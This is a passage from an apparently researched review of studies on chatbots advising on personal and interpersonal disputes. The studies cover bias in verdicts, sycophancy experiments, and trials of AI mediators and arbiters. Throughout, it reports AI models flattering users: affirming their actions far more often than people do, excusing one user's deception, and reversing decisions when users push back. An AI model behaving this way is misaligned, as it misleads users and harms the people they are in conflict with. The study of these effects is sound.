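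Abeliuk and colleagues distinguish three ways users reveal their identity: by stating it directly, through their dialect or writing style, and through surface markers such as names. Different cues to the same identity can lead to different results, so a model whose advice doesn't change when a user writes "I am a woman" might still give different advice to a user with a woman's name. A sound test keeps the request the same and examines the tone and content of the advice as well as the verdict. When Abeliuk and colleagues varied Chilean first names and surnames across nine kinds of task, the replies differed in vocabulary, stance and content, most consistently in employment tasks.

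In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models personal information about users, such as their personality and conversation history. This generally made the models more emotionally validating. Models acting as advisers also became more willing to challenge the user's assumptions, but models acting as social peers more often gave up their position when the user objected. Demographic information alone did not explain these effects. If a chatbot remembers months of a user's complaints about someone, that history may affect its answer about a dispute between them more than the user's gender does. The effect may also depend on whether the user treats the chatbot as an adviser or a friend.

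### Norms that apply to everyone

A model can treat every group alike and still judge them all by one culture's rules. Suppose it applies the rule that partners should be able to read each other's messages. It would blame Tom for deleting one and would blame a woman for the same act, so an attribute-swap test would show no bias. But people in a community that values privacy between partners, or treats condolences to a bereaved family as a duty, might think Tom did nothing wrong.

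In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's norms depend on the identity it is told to adopt. They had four models judge 131 relationship dilemmas that had divided human readers, using invented identities that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. Three of the models blamed the narrator most when given Chinese identities and least when given French ones. Politics and personality had stronger effects than country.

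These three models also blamed the narrator slightly more than human readers had, whatever identity the models adopted. The researchers chose only dilemmas on which people were evenly divided, so this result is consistent with the evidence that models often clear the narrator.

Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person shows what it associates with China, which may not be what people there think. To compare the models with people from different countries, Sharma and colleagues cite research by Kuba Krys and others, which found that people in more gender-equal societies had a weaker tendency to view women more favourably than men. When the models adopted 19 national identities, their slant showed no clear relationship with gender equality. In the three models that changed their verdicts often enough to analyse, people who had a conflict with a woman still received more blame under every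 identity.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking people in several countries to judge the same disputes, then checking whose verdicts the model matches when it has no assigned identity. AITA can't provide this comparison because its users are mostly young, female and American. A model that agrees closely with them could be applying their norms to everyone else.

### The same verdict for different reasons

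A model may reach the same verdict as people but explain the behaviour differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups totalling 867 people. The models and the people judged a doctor who knew about fraudulent billing and either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

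Most of the models, like the people, rated the doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud. But in the smaller human group, reporting did not change how much people thought the doctor wanted to help others, and it made the doctor seem 0.66 points more hostile on a six-point scale. All five models rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, with no consistent increase in hostility ratings.

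If a friend had told Ines about the deleted message, a person and a chatbot might both say the friend did the right thing. The person might also wonder whether the friend wanted to cause trouble, while the chatbot might mention only the friend's concern for Ines. A test that compared only their verdicts would count the two answers as agreeing, although they could lead Ines to treat the friend very differently.

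### One judge for many couples

Friends are biased too, but usually in different directions. Ines's sister may dislike Tom, his brother may defend him, and a colleague may think all couples should share their passwords. If Ines asks several people, some of their errors will cancel out. She also knows her sister well enough to discount her opinion.

The benefit of asking more people depends on how similar their errors are. If each adviser's error has variance σ² and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n opinions is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. For ten friends whose errors are independent, this is 10% of the variance for one friend. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 82%, so asking more people hardly helps. Asking ten copies of the same chatbot is much like asking ten friends whose errors are highly correlated.

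Couples who consult the same model get verdicts with the same slant. If a model had a net gender slant of 5 percentage points, near the top of Sharma and colleagues' range, changing a man to a woman in each of a million quarrels would shift a net 50,000 verdicts in women's favour. No single couple could detect this, because each verdict might seem reasonable on its own.

However, friends' biases are not fully independent. Ines's friends may share the tendency to view women more favourably, which psychologists first documented in people, and they probably share many of her culture's norms. If they were all on her side, replacing them with a chatbot could reduce bias. The concern about a shared judge is strongest when a chatbot replaces advisers who would have disagreed with one another.

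Checking one chatbot's answer against another company's may or may not help catch bias. Pikuliak found similar patterns of bias across most of the 12 models and suggests that developers use similar training methods and sometimes train on competitors' outputs. Bolzoni and Capraro found much larger differences between models. Neither study shows how often two models make the same mistake about the same quarrel, which anyone comparing their answers would need to know.

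To show that a shared judge affects society, researchers would also need evidence of what people do with its verdicts. They could randomly assign couples to models with known, opposite slants, then check whether men and women differed in how often they apologised, gave way or left. To test whether one model was making a community's norms more uniform, they could have people judge the same set of quarrels every year. If disagreement fell faster among regular users of the model than among similar people who didn't consult it, and the users' verdicts moved toward the model's, that would be good evidence of its influence.

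## Experiments in which people discuss their own conflicts with AI

Tests of models can't show how advice affects people, because nobody in them receives it. A person might disagree with a chatbot's verdict on a dispute and apologise anyway. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) combines a test of 11 models with three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments gave people slanted advice and measured how it affected them. In the last experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

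### How often the models backed the user

The researchers first measured how often each model affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 AITA posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of the AITA posts and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

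The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. Both phrases suggest a relative increase, but the figure is a gap in percentage points. People affirmed the user in 39% of their replies to the requests for everyday advice. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list a rate for each model, and the average is about 87%. That is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than double it, whereas a 49% relative increase over the human rate would give only 58%.

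The forum had affirmed none of the AITA posters, so a relative increase cannot be calculated for those posts. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% figure covers both the everyday requests and the AITA posts, which is consistent with gaps of 48 and 51 percentage points.

The 87% covers only replies that took a clear side, so it doesn't mean that chatbots endorse nearly everything people tell them. In the preprint, more than half of every model's replies to the everyday requests took no clear side, as did about two thirds of the human replies. When the researchers counted clear endorsements as a share of all replies, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than people did.

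Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that online comments may be a poor baseline, because people flatter one another in real life too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. That is the relevant comparison for someone who wants a neutral opinion, but it doesn't show that a chatbot backs a user more than her best friend would. The reply leaves that question open. Simanaitis (2026) quotes from the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

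### Assigning the verdict at random

To find out how affirmation affects people, the researchers controlled which verdict each participant received. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four AITA disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had cleared them. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and starts crying.

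Each participant then read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the second, 801 people read only machine-like replies. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written the reply and others that another person had, though an AI had written all the replies.

The third experiment used participants' own conflicts. Recruits saw up to four example conflicts and took part only if they had been through something very similar. In one example, much like Tom's side of his quarrel with Ines, someone goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner, who then thinks they were being secretive. Participants described their conflict to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight turns. Some got a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable,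 justified, and morally acceptable", and the others got one instructed to treat them as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could raise the idea of an apology unless the user asked about it.

Cheng and colleagues call the second version non-sycophantic, but "critical" is a better description. It had to find the user at fault whatever had happened, so it wasn't impartial. The sycophantic version was closer to the products people use. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, both models endorsed users' actions at rates similar to the sycophantic version's.

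### More certain of being right, less willing to make amends

After reading the reply or finishing the chat, participants rated how right or wrong they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers into a score for willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how people who received sycophantic advice differed from those who received critical advice, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

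| Experiment | Conflict | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (804 people) | Imagined | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Second (801 people) | Imagined | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Third (800 people) | Participant's own | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

All of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the live chat, the figures imply that the average sense of being right was about 4.2 with the critical AI, close to the midpoint of the scale, and about 5.2 with the sycophantic one. A single eight-turn conversation produced that difference. The effect on willingness to repair was smaller, at about half a point.

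Both effects were smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. This may be because people know far more about their own conflicts than about those in a short story, and may have made up their minds long ago. But the live chat also differed in other ways, including its length and the kinds of conflict people brought, so the experiments can't show why its effects were smaller.

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after critical advice and 50% after sycophantic advice. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody received the messages. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were right or wrong, so the verdict they had just read was especially relevant.

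The sycophantic AI may have discouraged repair by drawing attention away from the other person. In the live chats, it considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical AI did this much more often. If Tom had taken part, the sycophantic AI would probably have talked about his reasons for deleting the message and said little about how Ines felt when she found out. However, the researchers randomised the verdict, not how much the AI discussed the other person, and an AI that has to explain why the user was wrong will naturally say more about the person they wronged.

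Across the experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted this AI 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Choi and Chao's participants similarly judged a decision-maker fairer after winning a dispute than after losing one. Users who judge a chatbot by how good its answers seem would therefore tend to return to the one that is less likely to challenge them.

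### Did people notice the slant?

Stanford's account reports that participants found the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective "at the same rate", which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. In the preprint, this finding comes from participants' written comments rather than ratings. After receiving the advice, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and GPT-4o checked whether each comment described it as objective, fair or unbiased. About 7% of comments on the sycophantic AI did so, compared with 8% of those on the non-sycophantic AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

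More than 90% of participants in each group therefore didn't mention objectivity. They may have thought the AI was objective, thought it was biased or not considered the question. Cheng and colleagues describe the analysis as limited and exploratory. It shows that similarly small numbers of people volunteered that the AI was objective, but it doesn't show that people thought the two AIs were equally objective.

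In their comments, some participants called an AI "fair" or "objective" when it was instructed to take their side, and about as many said something similar of an AI instructed to blame them, though neither AI was impartial. People who expect chatbots to flatter them may take criticism as a sign of neutrality, but the experiments didn't test this.

A sycophantic reply can be hard to recognise because it may not contain obvious praise. Stanford's article describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like detached analysis, but it excuses the deception. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in the article that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred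 and morally dogmatic.

### Does believing an adviser is objective increase its influence?

Only the second experiment, with imagined disputes, measured how objective participants thought the adviser was. The difference between the effects of sycophantic and critical advice was larger among those who saw the adviser as more objective. The estimated interaction, or the change in this difference as perceived objectivity rises, was 0.72 for the sense of being right and −0.52 for willingness to repair. Both remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

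This experiment is the most direct evidence that an adviser's slant and people's belief in its neutrality reinforce each other. Cheng and colleagues write in their reply to Meng that "perceptions of objectivity make sycophancy more pernicious". But the experiment doesn't establish that causal claim, because the researchers randomised the advice but did not randomise participants' belief in the adviser's objectivity. Participants rated its objectivity after reading the advice, so the advice could have affected their ratings.

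An invented example shows how this could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the participants already think they were right and would rate themselves 6, while the other half think they were wrong and would rate themselves 2. Suppose also that the advice changes nobody's mind, and that people call an adviser objective whenever it agrees with them.

| | Average sense of being right after sycophantic advice | Average sense of being right after critical advice | Difference |
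|---|---|---|---|
| People who call the adviser objective | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| People who don't | 2 | 6 | −4 |

Sycophantic advice can appear to have a powerful effect on people who think the adviser is objective even when it has influenced no one. In the experiment, the advice did influence people on average, and random assignment rules out this possibility for the overall effect, but not for the extra effect among people who saw the adviser as objective. People who are easily persuaded might also tend to think well of any adviser, which would create a similar pattern.

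Half the participants in this experiment thought a person had advised them, so its measure of perceived objectivity also wasn't specific to machines. The live-chat experiment didn't measure perceived objectivity. Nobody has therefore shown that people who believe an AI is neutral are more influenced by its slant when they discuss their own conflicts.

Researchers could test the causal claim by changing what participants believe about the chatbot before it advises them. They might tell a random half that independent testers had found the chatbot even-handed, then compare its influence on the two groups. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did nearly the reverse in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with the sycophantic AI from the live chat, and showed some of them a banner warning that it might agree with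 them even when they were wrong.

The warnings lowered ratings of the AI's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations but didn't detectably change people's sense of being right or their willingness to repair. The experiment can't settle whether belief in the AI's objectivity affects these outcomes, because the warnings barely changed that belief. Even if the sense of being right fell by as much as perceived objectivity did, the expected effect would be only 0.11 standard deviations. The two estimates were reductions of 0.08 and 0.09, and their margins of error included both 0.11 and zero.

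*AI-Supported Information Seeking* offers some indirect support from an experiment on a political topic, ranked-choice voting. Participants with stronger machine-heuristic beliefs were more susceptible to the biased information they were given, but those with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible. A favourable view of AI therefore doesn't always make people easier to influence.

### The same reply from a person or an AI

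The second experiment randomised whether participants were told their adviser was an AI or a human. If people accept a chatbot's verdict because machines seem neutral, the same reply should influence them more when they think a machine wrote it. Cheng and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on participants' sense of being right or their willingness to repair the relationship. They also found no sign that it changed how strongly sycophancy affected participants.

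Participants did notice the label. When they thought a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and the writer's moral integrity 1.09 points higher, and they were more willing to ask the same source again. Although they trusted the AI less, it influenced them about as much.

This counts against the simplest version of the claim that the effect comes from the reply being from a machine. Participants seem to have responded to the content of the reply, which told them they were right or wrong and gave reasons. A persuasive message telling Ines that Tom had betrayed her might affect her similarly whether it came from a chatbot or a stranger on a forum.

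The result does not rule out the machine heuristic. Participants may have thought the AI was less biased but also less able to understand the dispute, and these opposite effects may have cancelled out. The human in the experiment was also a stranger with no apparent stake in the dispute, so participants had little reason to suspect either source of favouritism. A chatbot might have more influence than Ines's sister, even if it has no more influence than a stranger. The published margins of error also suggest that the experiment could have missed a modest difference, of up to about half a point, in how much the two sources affected participants' sense of being right.

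The belief that machines are neutral could also lead people to take a quarrel to a chatbot that they would never take to a stranger, or to show its answer to the other person as an independent finding. In these experiments the researchers provided the adviser, so participants never had to decide whom to ask.

Tone also made little difference in the first experiment, where warm and machine-like replies had similar effects on participants' sense of being right and their willingness to repair the relationship. Participants who were more positive about AI did become more convinced that they were right after sycophantic advice, but the preprint found no reliable sign of this in the live chat. Neither a friendly tone nor enthusiasm for AI seems to explain why the advice influenced people.

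### What changes when the comparison is a neutral AI

Cheng and colleagues compared advice that backed the user with advice that blamed them, so their results could come from the sycophantic AI making people more confident or from the critical AI making them doubt themselves. Both probably happened, but the experiments can't show how much each contributed. The researchers had considered a neutral condition and found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

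In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels of validation, from critical to gushing, and collected about 1,000 valid responses to them. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point, then fell. People who prefer a sycophantic AI to one that blames them might therefore prefer a moderately supportive AI to both, which a study comparing only the two extremes would not detect. Yu and Rau measured participants' impressions of the replies but not whether participants wanted to make amends.

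Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral AI for five studies. It generated each reply without instructions to take a side, then removed any remaining praise or validation. The team also asked 1,099 people about conflict scenarios after a single conversation with a sycophantic or neutral AI. The sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

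This result weakens the idea that sycophancy reduces repair by making people forget the other person's point of view. It also suggests that part of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the critical AI. But it isn't a direct failure to replicate, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or being unwilling to apologise. Tom could decide that he had done nothing wrong without blaming Ines.

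If so, the main problem with a sycophantic chatbot may be that it fails to correct people who are wrong, rather than that it makes them much more certain. That failure would still matter to the person waiting for an apology. But a critical AI could persuade someone to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

### Three weeks of advice

The effects of seeking personal advice from chatbots might build up or fade with repeated use. In the longest of the five studies, 1,364 adults, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, were randomly assigned to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their reasoning, or no AI. Those with an AI had up to 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from topics in which someone had done or was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting their sleep.

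Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects when they compared the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others. The gap between their inclination to seek advice from the AI and their inclination to seek it from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

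The researchers attribute these changes to feeling understood. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. This explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the objectivity explanation, because the researchers measured feeling understood and did not assign it at random.

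The sycophantic AI didn't significantly reduce intellectual humility or make people feel less understood by other humans. Its users were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. This again suggests that some of the effect on certainty in the *Science* experiments came from the contrast with a critical adviser.

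Three shorter studies help explain why people might return to a sycophantic AI.

| Participants | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Support people want from an AI or someone close to them | They wanted more emotional support (0.77 standard deviations) and reassurance about themselves (0.64) from people |
| 391 | A conversation with a sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (0.54) and reassurance (0.73), but not significantly more information |
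| 592 | Expectations of a friend, partner or relative after such a conversation | After the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more that they had already talked enough (0.26) |

The last result matters for a quarrel because people can discover a mistake by talking to someone else. If Ines feels she has already discussed Tom's message enough, she may not mention it to the friend who knows about the funeral. The study measured what people expected of such a conversation, not whether they later had one.

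In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, whereas those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some people can recognise a difference in objectivity when they compare advisers side by side, an opportunity that participants in the *Science* experiments didn't have. But as in the hiring experiments, being seen as objective doesn't make an adviser the most popular choice.

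Neither paper led by Ibrahim is an independent replication of the *Science* results. Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee worked on both. The warning-label experiment used the same live-chat method but gave everyone the sycophantic AI, so it can't show whether the original difference appears again. The main effects did appear in all three *Science* experiments, so those experiments support one another.

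### Whose conflicts the experiments covered

All participants in the *Science* experiments were fluent English speakers living in the United States. Cheng and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where social norms are very different. For instance, a chatbot's verdict might have less effect on whether people apologise to an older relative in a community that expects them to do so regardless of who was at fault.

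The live chat also covered a narrow range of conflicts. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor ones to avoid distressing people, and more than half of the 1,713 recruits didn't qualify. In all four screening examples, the participant had upset someone else. The results therefore apply more clearly to Tom, who has to decide whether to apologise, than to Ines, who found the deleted message. For someone in her position, a sycophantic chatbot might do more harm by encouraging her to break up with her partner or demand a larger apology. The repair questions didn't measure either of these effects.

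The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did. A half-point difference in willingness to repair may not predict who actually apologises. Later behaviour would be difficult to test fairly, because the researchers told everyone at the end that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment. They were right to do so, but it would probably have weakened any effect on what participants did next.

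The researchers heard from only one person in each conflict. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think the participant was at fault. In the live chats, the researchers assigned the AI's stance without knowing who was right, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. To find out how often the advice misled someone, researchers would need both people's accounts of the same quarrel and a judgement from people who had read both. They could then follow the pair for a few weeks to see whether either apologised and whether the other thought the apology was deserved.

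## Trials of AI mediators that hear both parties

If Ines and Tom both described their quarrel to the same chatbot, Tom could mention the funeral, and the chatbot would no longer have only one user to please. It could still act as an arbiter and say who was wrong, but most AI systems for two parties are mediators. Researchers have tested them mainly in simulated disputes between strangers.

### What a second account repairs

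Under Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, Tom's taking part solves some problems and leaves others.

| Rule | What improves when Tom takes part | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Tom gives his own account | He may not get to see or answer Ines's |
| Accuracy | The AI learns about the funeral | Nobody checks whether either account is true |
| Bias suppression | There is no single user to agree with | The AI may favour women, or whoever argues better |
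| Correctability | Either partner can object straight away | They may have nobody else to appeal to |
| Consistency | Both accounts go through one procedure | The result may depend on whose account comes first |
| Ethicality | Tom can agree or refuse to share his messages | He may feel pressed to take part |

How much Tom gains depends on the mediator's design. Product Hunt's *Mediator* (2026), a listing for a couples app launched in April, describes an AI that exchanges private messages with each partner and never shows them to the other. Privacy may make both partners more honest, but Tom can't correct Ines's claims if he never sees them. He could answer them in a shared chat, though he and Ines might just keep arguing there.

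### Preparing one party at a time

Human mediators often speak to each party alone before bringing them together, a step called pre-mediation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI to do this and compared it with professional mediators. Their 38 student participants each played one of three housemates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared for the negotiation with the AI and 18 with a human, in conversations of eight to ten minutes. The AI had no information about what the other two housemates wanted.

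Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). People who come to care more about an issue such as quiet hours are probably less willing to compromise on it. Even if such an AI favoured no one, it could make all the housemates more stubborn by preparing each of them separately.

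Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm people only when this was useful and to ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" A second program checked each message before the AI sent it, and they made that program much stricter. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8%. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, which might be because the AI was less flattering or because the sample was small. Bergen and Kraus report the importance ratings only for the first version, so it isn't clear that the second made anyone more flexible.

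The study is too small to settle much. Its survey results may come from fewer than 20 students, because some of the published averages are impossible with 20 whole-number answers but possible with 15.

### An AI between an angry buyer and seller

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is the most direct trial of an AI that deals with both sides at once. 164 Americans recruited online each played a seller in a text chat about a basketball jersey. The buyer thought the seller had sent the wrong jersey, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, and sellers could earn a bonus for getting what they had said they wanted most.

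Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 59 had none. The human mediators were also online recruits, with short instructions and no professional training. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to step in and GPT-5 wrote the messages. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side ranked the issues. The buyer was always another AI, GPT-4o, so every dispute was between a person and a program.

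The AI was better than the human mediators at calming the sellers. A language model scored the emotion in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1, and negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after them. It didn't fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. It also didn't fall in the unmediated chats at the points where the AI would have stepped in, which makes it less likely that the sellers were cooling off by themselves.

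The scores are a rough measure, though. They correlated moderately with people's own ratings of anger (0.58) and hardly at all with their ratings of sadness or fear. For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions was not quite statistically significant.

Hale and Gratch also examined joint gains, the extra value two sides create by trading things they care about unequally. A buyer who mostly wants a refund and a seller who mostly wants a bad review removed can both do well if the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more the AI tended to outperform the human mediators on the total value of the deal, but this result was also just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

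The AI may have done better because it suggested trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the human mediators. One AI message offered a choice between a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and a partial refund if the buyer kept it. A typical suggestion from a human mediator was that both sides would have to make some compromises.

Neither AI nor human mediators clearly helped people settle. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

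Hale and Gratch also instructed the AI mediator to be neutral but report no ratings of how impartial it seemed. The sellers apparently learned only in the debriefing which of the other participants had been an AI, so their reactions can't show whether people trust a mediator more because it is a machine.

An AI that makes so many proposals also has more ways to be partial, because a mediator who drafts the deal influences which deals the parties consider. It might repeatedly propose that Tom be the one to apologise without ever saying that he was wrong.

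### Scoring models on recorded disputes

The same research group had earlier used the jersey dispute without letting an AI take part. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the records of 1,782 disputes between two people. After each exchange, the model rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 in those that ended with one. They were also higher when the parties had reported more frustration.

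In a second test, 106 people each read part of a dispute and compared the model's intervention with one by an untrained human, without knowing which was which. Seventy-one chose the model's and 35 chose the human's. None of them had a stake in the dispute, and someone the mediator had just asked to give up a refund might have chosen differently.

The researchers then collected 98 new disputes in which a human mediated between two people. Parties felt the process was fairer when the mediator had stepped in at about the same points as GPT-4o would have. In the half of the disputes with the closest match, 11% ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half. This doesn't show that copying the model's timing would help, because some disputes may have been both easier to settle and more likely to produce a match. The mediators also rated their own performance higher than the parties did,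 which is a reason to ask the parties how well the mediator did.

Other studies rely partly or entirely on simulated disputants. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Reddit arguments, partly by simulating how the users would respond. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), models played the mediator and all the parties in disputes based on 330 real Chinese civil cases. Legal experts compared simulated and human versions of 20 disputes and usually saw no difference in how well the mediator attended to fairness. When they did see one, they preferred the human version five times and the simulated one twice. Simulations like these allow thousands of trials, but the simulated parties have no real relationship at stake.

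### Who speaks first and who argues better

An arbiter that hears both sides needs to be open to persuasion, but it shouldn't rule for a party just because that party argues more skillfully. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (different models, or the same model with different settings) decided who should win.

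Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. For the largest commercial models, the range was 11% to 18%. Only eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured one position, three the first party and five the second. Order affected the other 12 less predictably, so a rule such as "let the accused speak last" wouldn't correct the effect. A service could instead run each case in both orders and give no verdict if the answers differed.

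The advocate's skill mattered too. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A better advocate's advantage isn't necessarily unfair, because it may come from raising points the judge had missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had every advocate write one set of arguments from the facts alone and another after seeing a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had lost only for lack of good points, the summary should have closed much of the gap. The gap shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but not significantly for any of them. In a further test, the same advocate did slightly better with the summary than without it before all four judges tested. The points an advocate makes therefore matter, but the effects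 were small, so much of the advantage could still come from how well it argues.

This suggests that a machine may not be immune to Tom's eloquence, as Ines might have hoped. Whichever of them writes more fluently might have a similar advantage, as might someone who has a second chatbot polish their account. The cases also came with an agreed summary of the facts. People in a quarrel often disagree about the facts, so a confident storyteller could gain even more.

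Hearing both sides seems to reduce sycophancy. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case on the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the other side. The Claude models changed their decisions 31 to 59 percentage points more often when the argument came as a user's reply to the model's own decision than when they saw the same argument without that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, and argue that competing parties largely neutralise it because there is no single user's position to adopt.

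### When a machine visibly takes sides

Before language models could mediate, researchers studied how a machine's treatment of two people affects how they feel about each other. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which pairs of strangers answered personal questions, such as what matters most in a good life. A robot agreed or disagreed with each person before the pair settled on a joint answer.

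The first experiment, with 172 people, used a humanoid robot that could speak. Pairs felt closer when the robot agreed with them and more distant when it kept disagreeing. Whether it treated both people alike mattered less. The second experiment, with 150 people, used a robot that looked like a lamp and could only nod or shake its head. This time, pairs felt closer when the robot treated both people equally and more distant when it sided with one of them. They felt closest when it disagreed with both, perhaps because it gave them a common enemy.

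The robots' opinions had little effect on the joint answers. A machine can therefore affect a relationship even when nobody follows its advice, and Ines and Tom might resent a verdict they had both decided to ignore. But the two experiments were run in different countries with different kinds of participants, so the robots' design may not fully explain the contrast.

In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (2023), Claure, Kim and colleagues had 232 people play a version of Tetris in which two players worked together and an allocator decided who got each turn. People who got fewer turns than their partner felt more distant from that partner and thought the division less fair. Calling the allocator an AI instead of a human did not change how people saw it.

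The label did affect players' perceptions of their partner's dominance, but the paper's abstract and introduction describe this effect in ways that are hard to reconcile. The paper shows more clearly that people can hold an unequal division against the person who benefited, even though that person didn't choose it.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI for finding agreement, the Habermas Machine, works on public questions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The machine takes people's opinions on a social or political issue and writes several statements that the whole group might accept. It then predicts how much each member would like each statement and ranks the statements accordingly, as Bergen and Kraus explain. According to Hale and colleagues, groups that used it found common ground more often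 than groups with human mediators.

People who disagree about a public policy can endorse a statement and go home, but a couple like Ines and Tom have to act on whatever they agree to. They also disagree about what one of them did, and no wording can settle whether Tom hid the message out of guilt. There is also no majority in a group of two, and the statement most acceptable to both may be vague, such as "we should be more open with each other". The method seems better suited to setting rules for the future, such as what each will tell the other about old partners, than to assigning blame for the past.

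### Services people can already use

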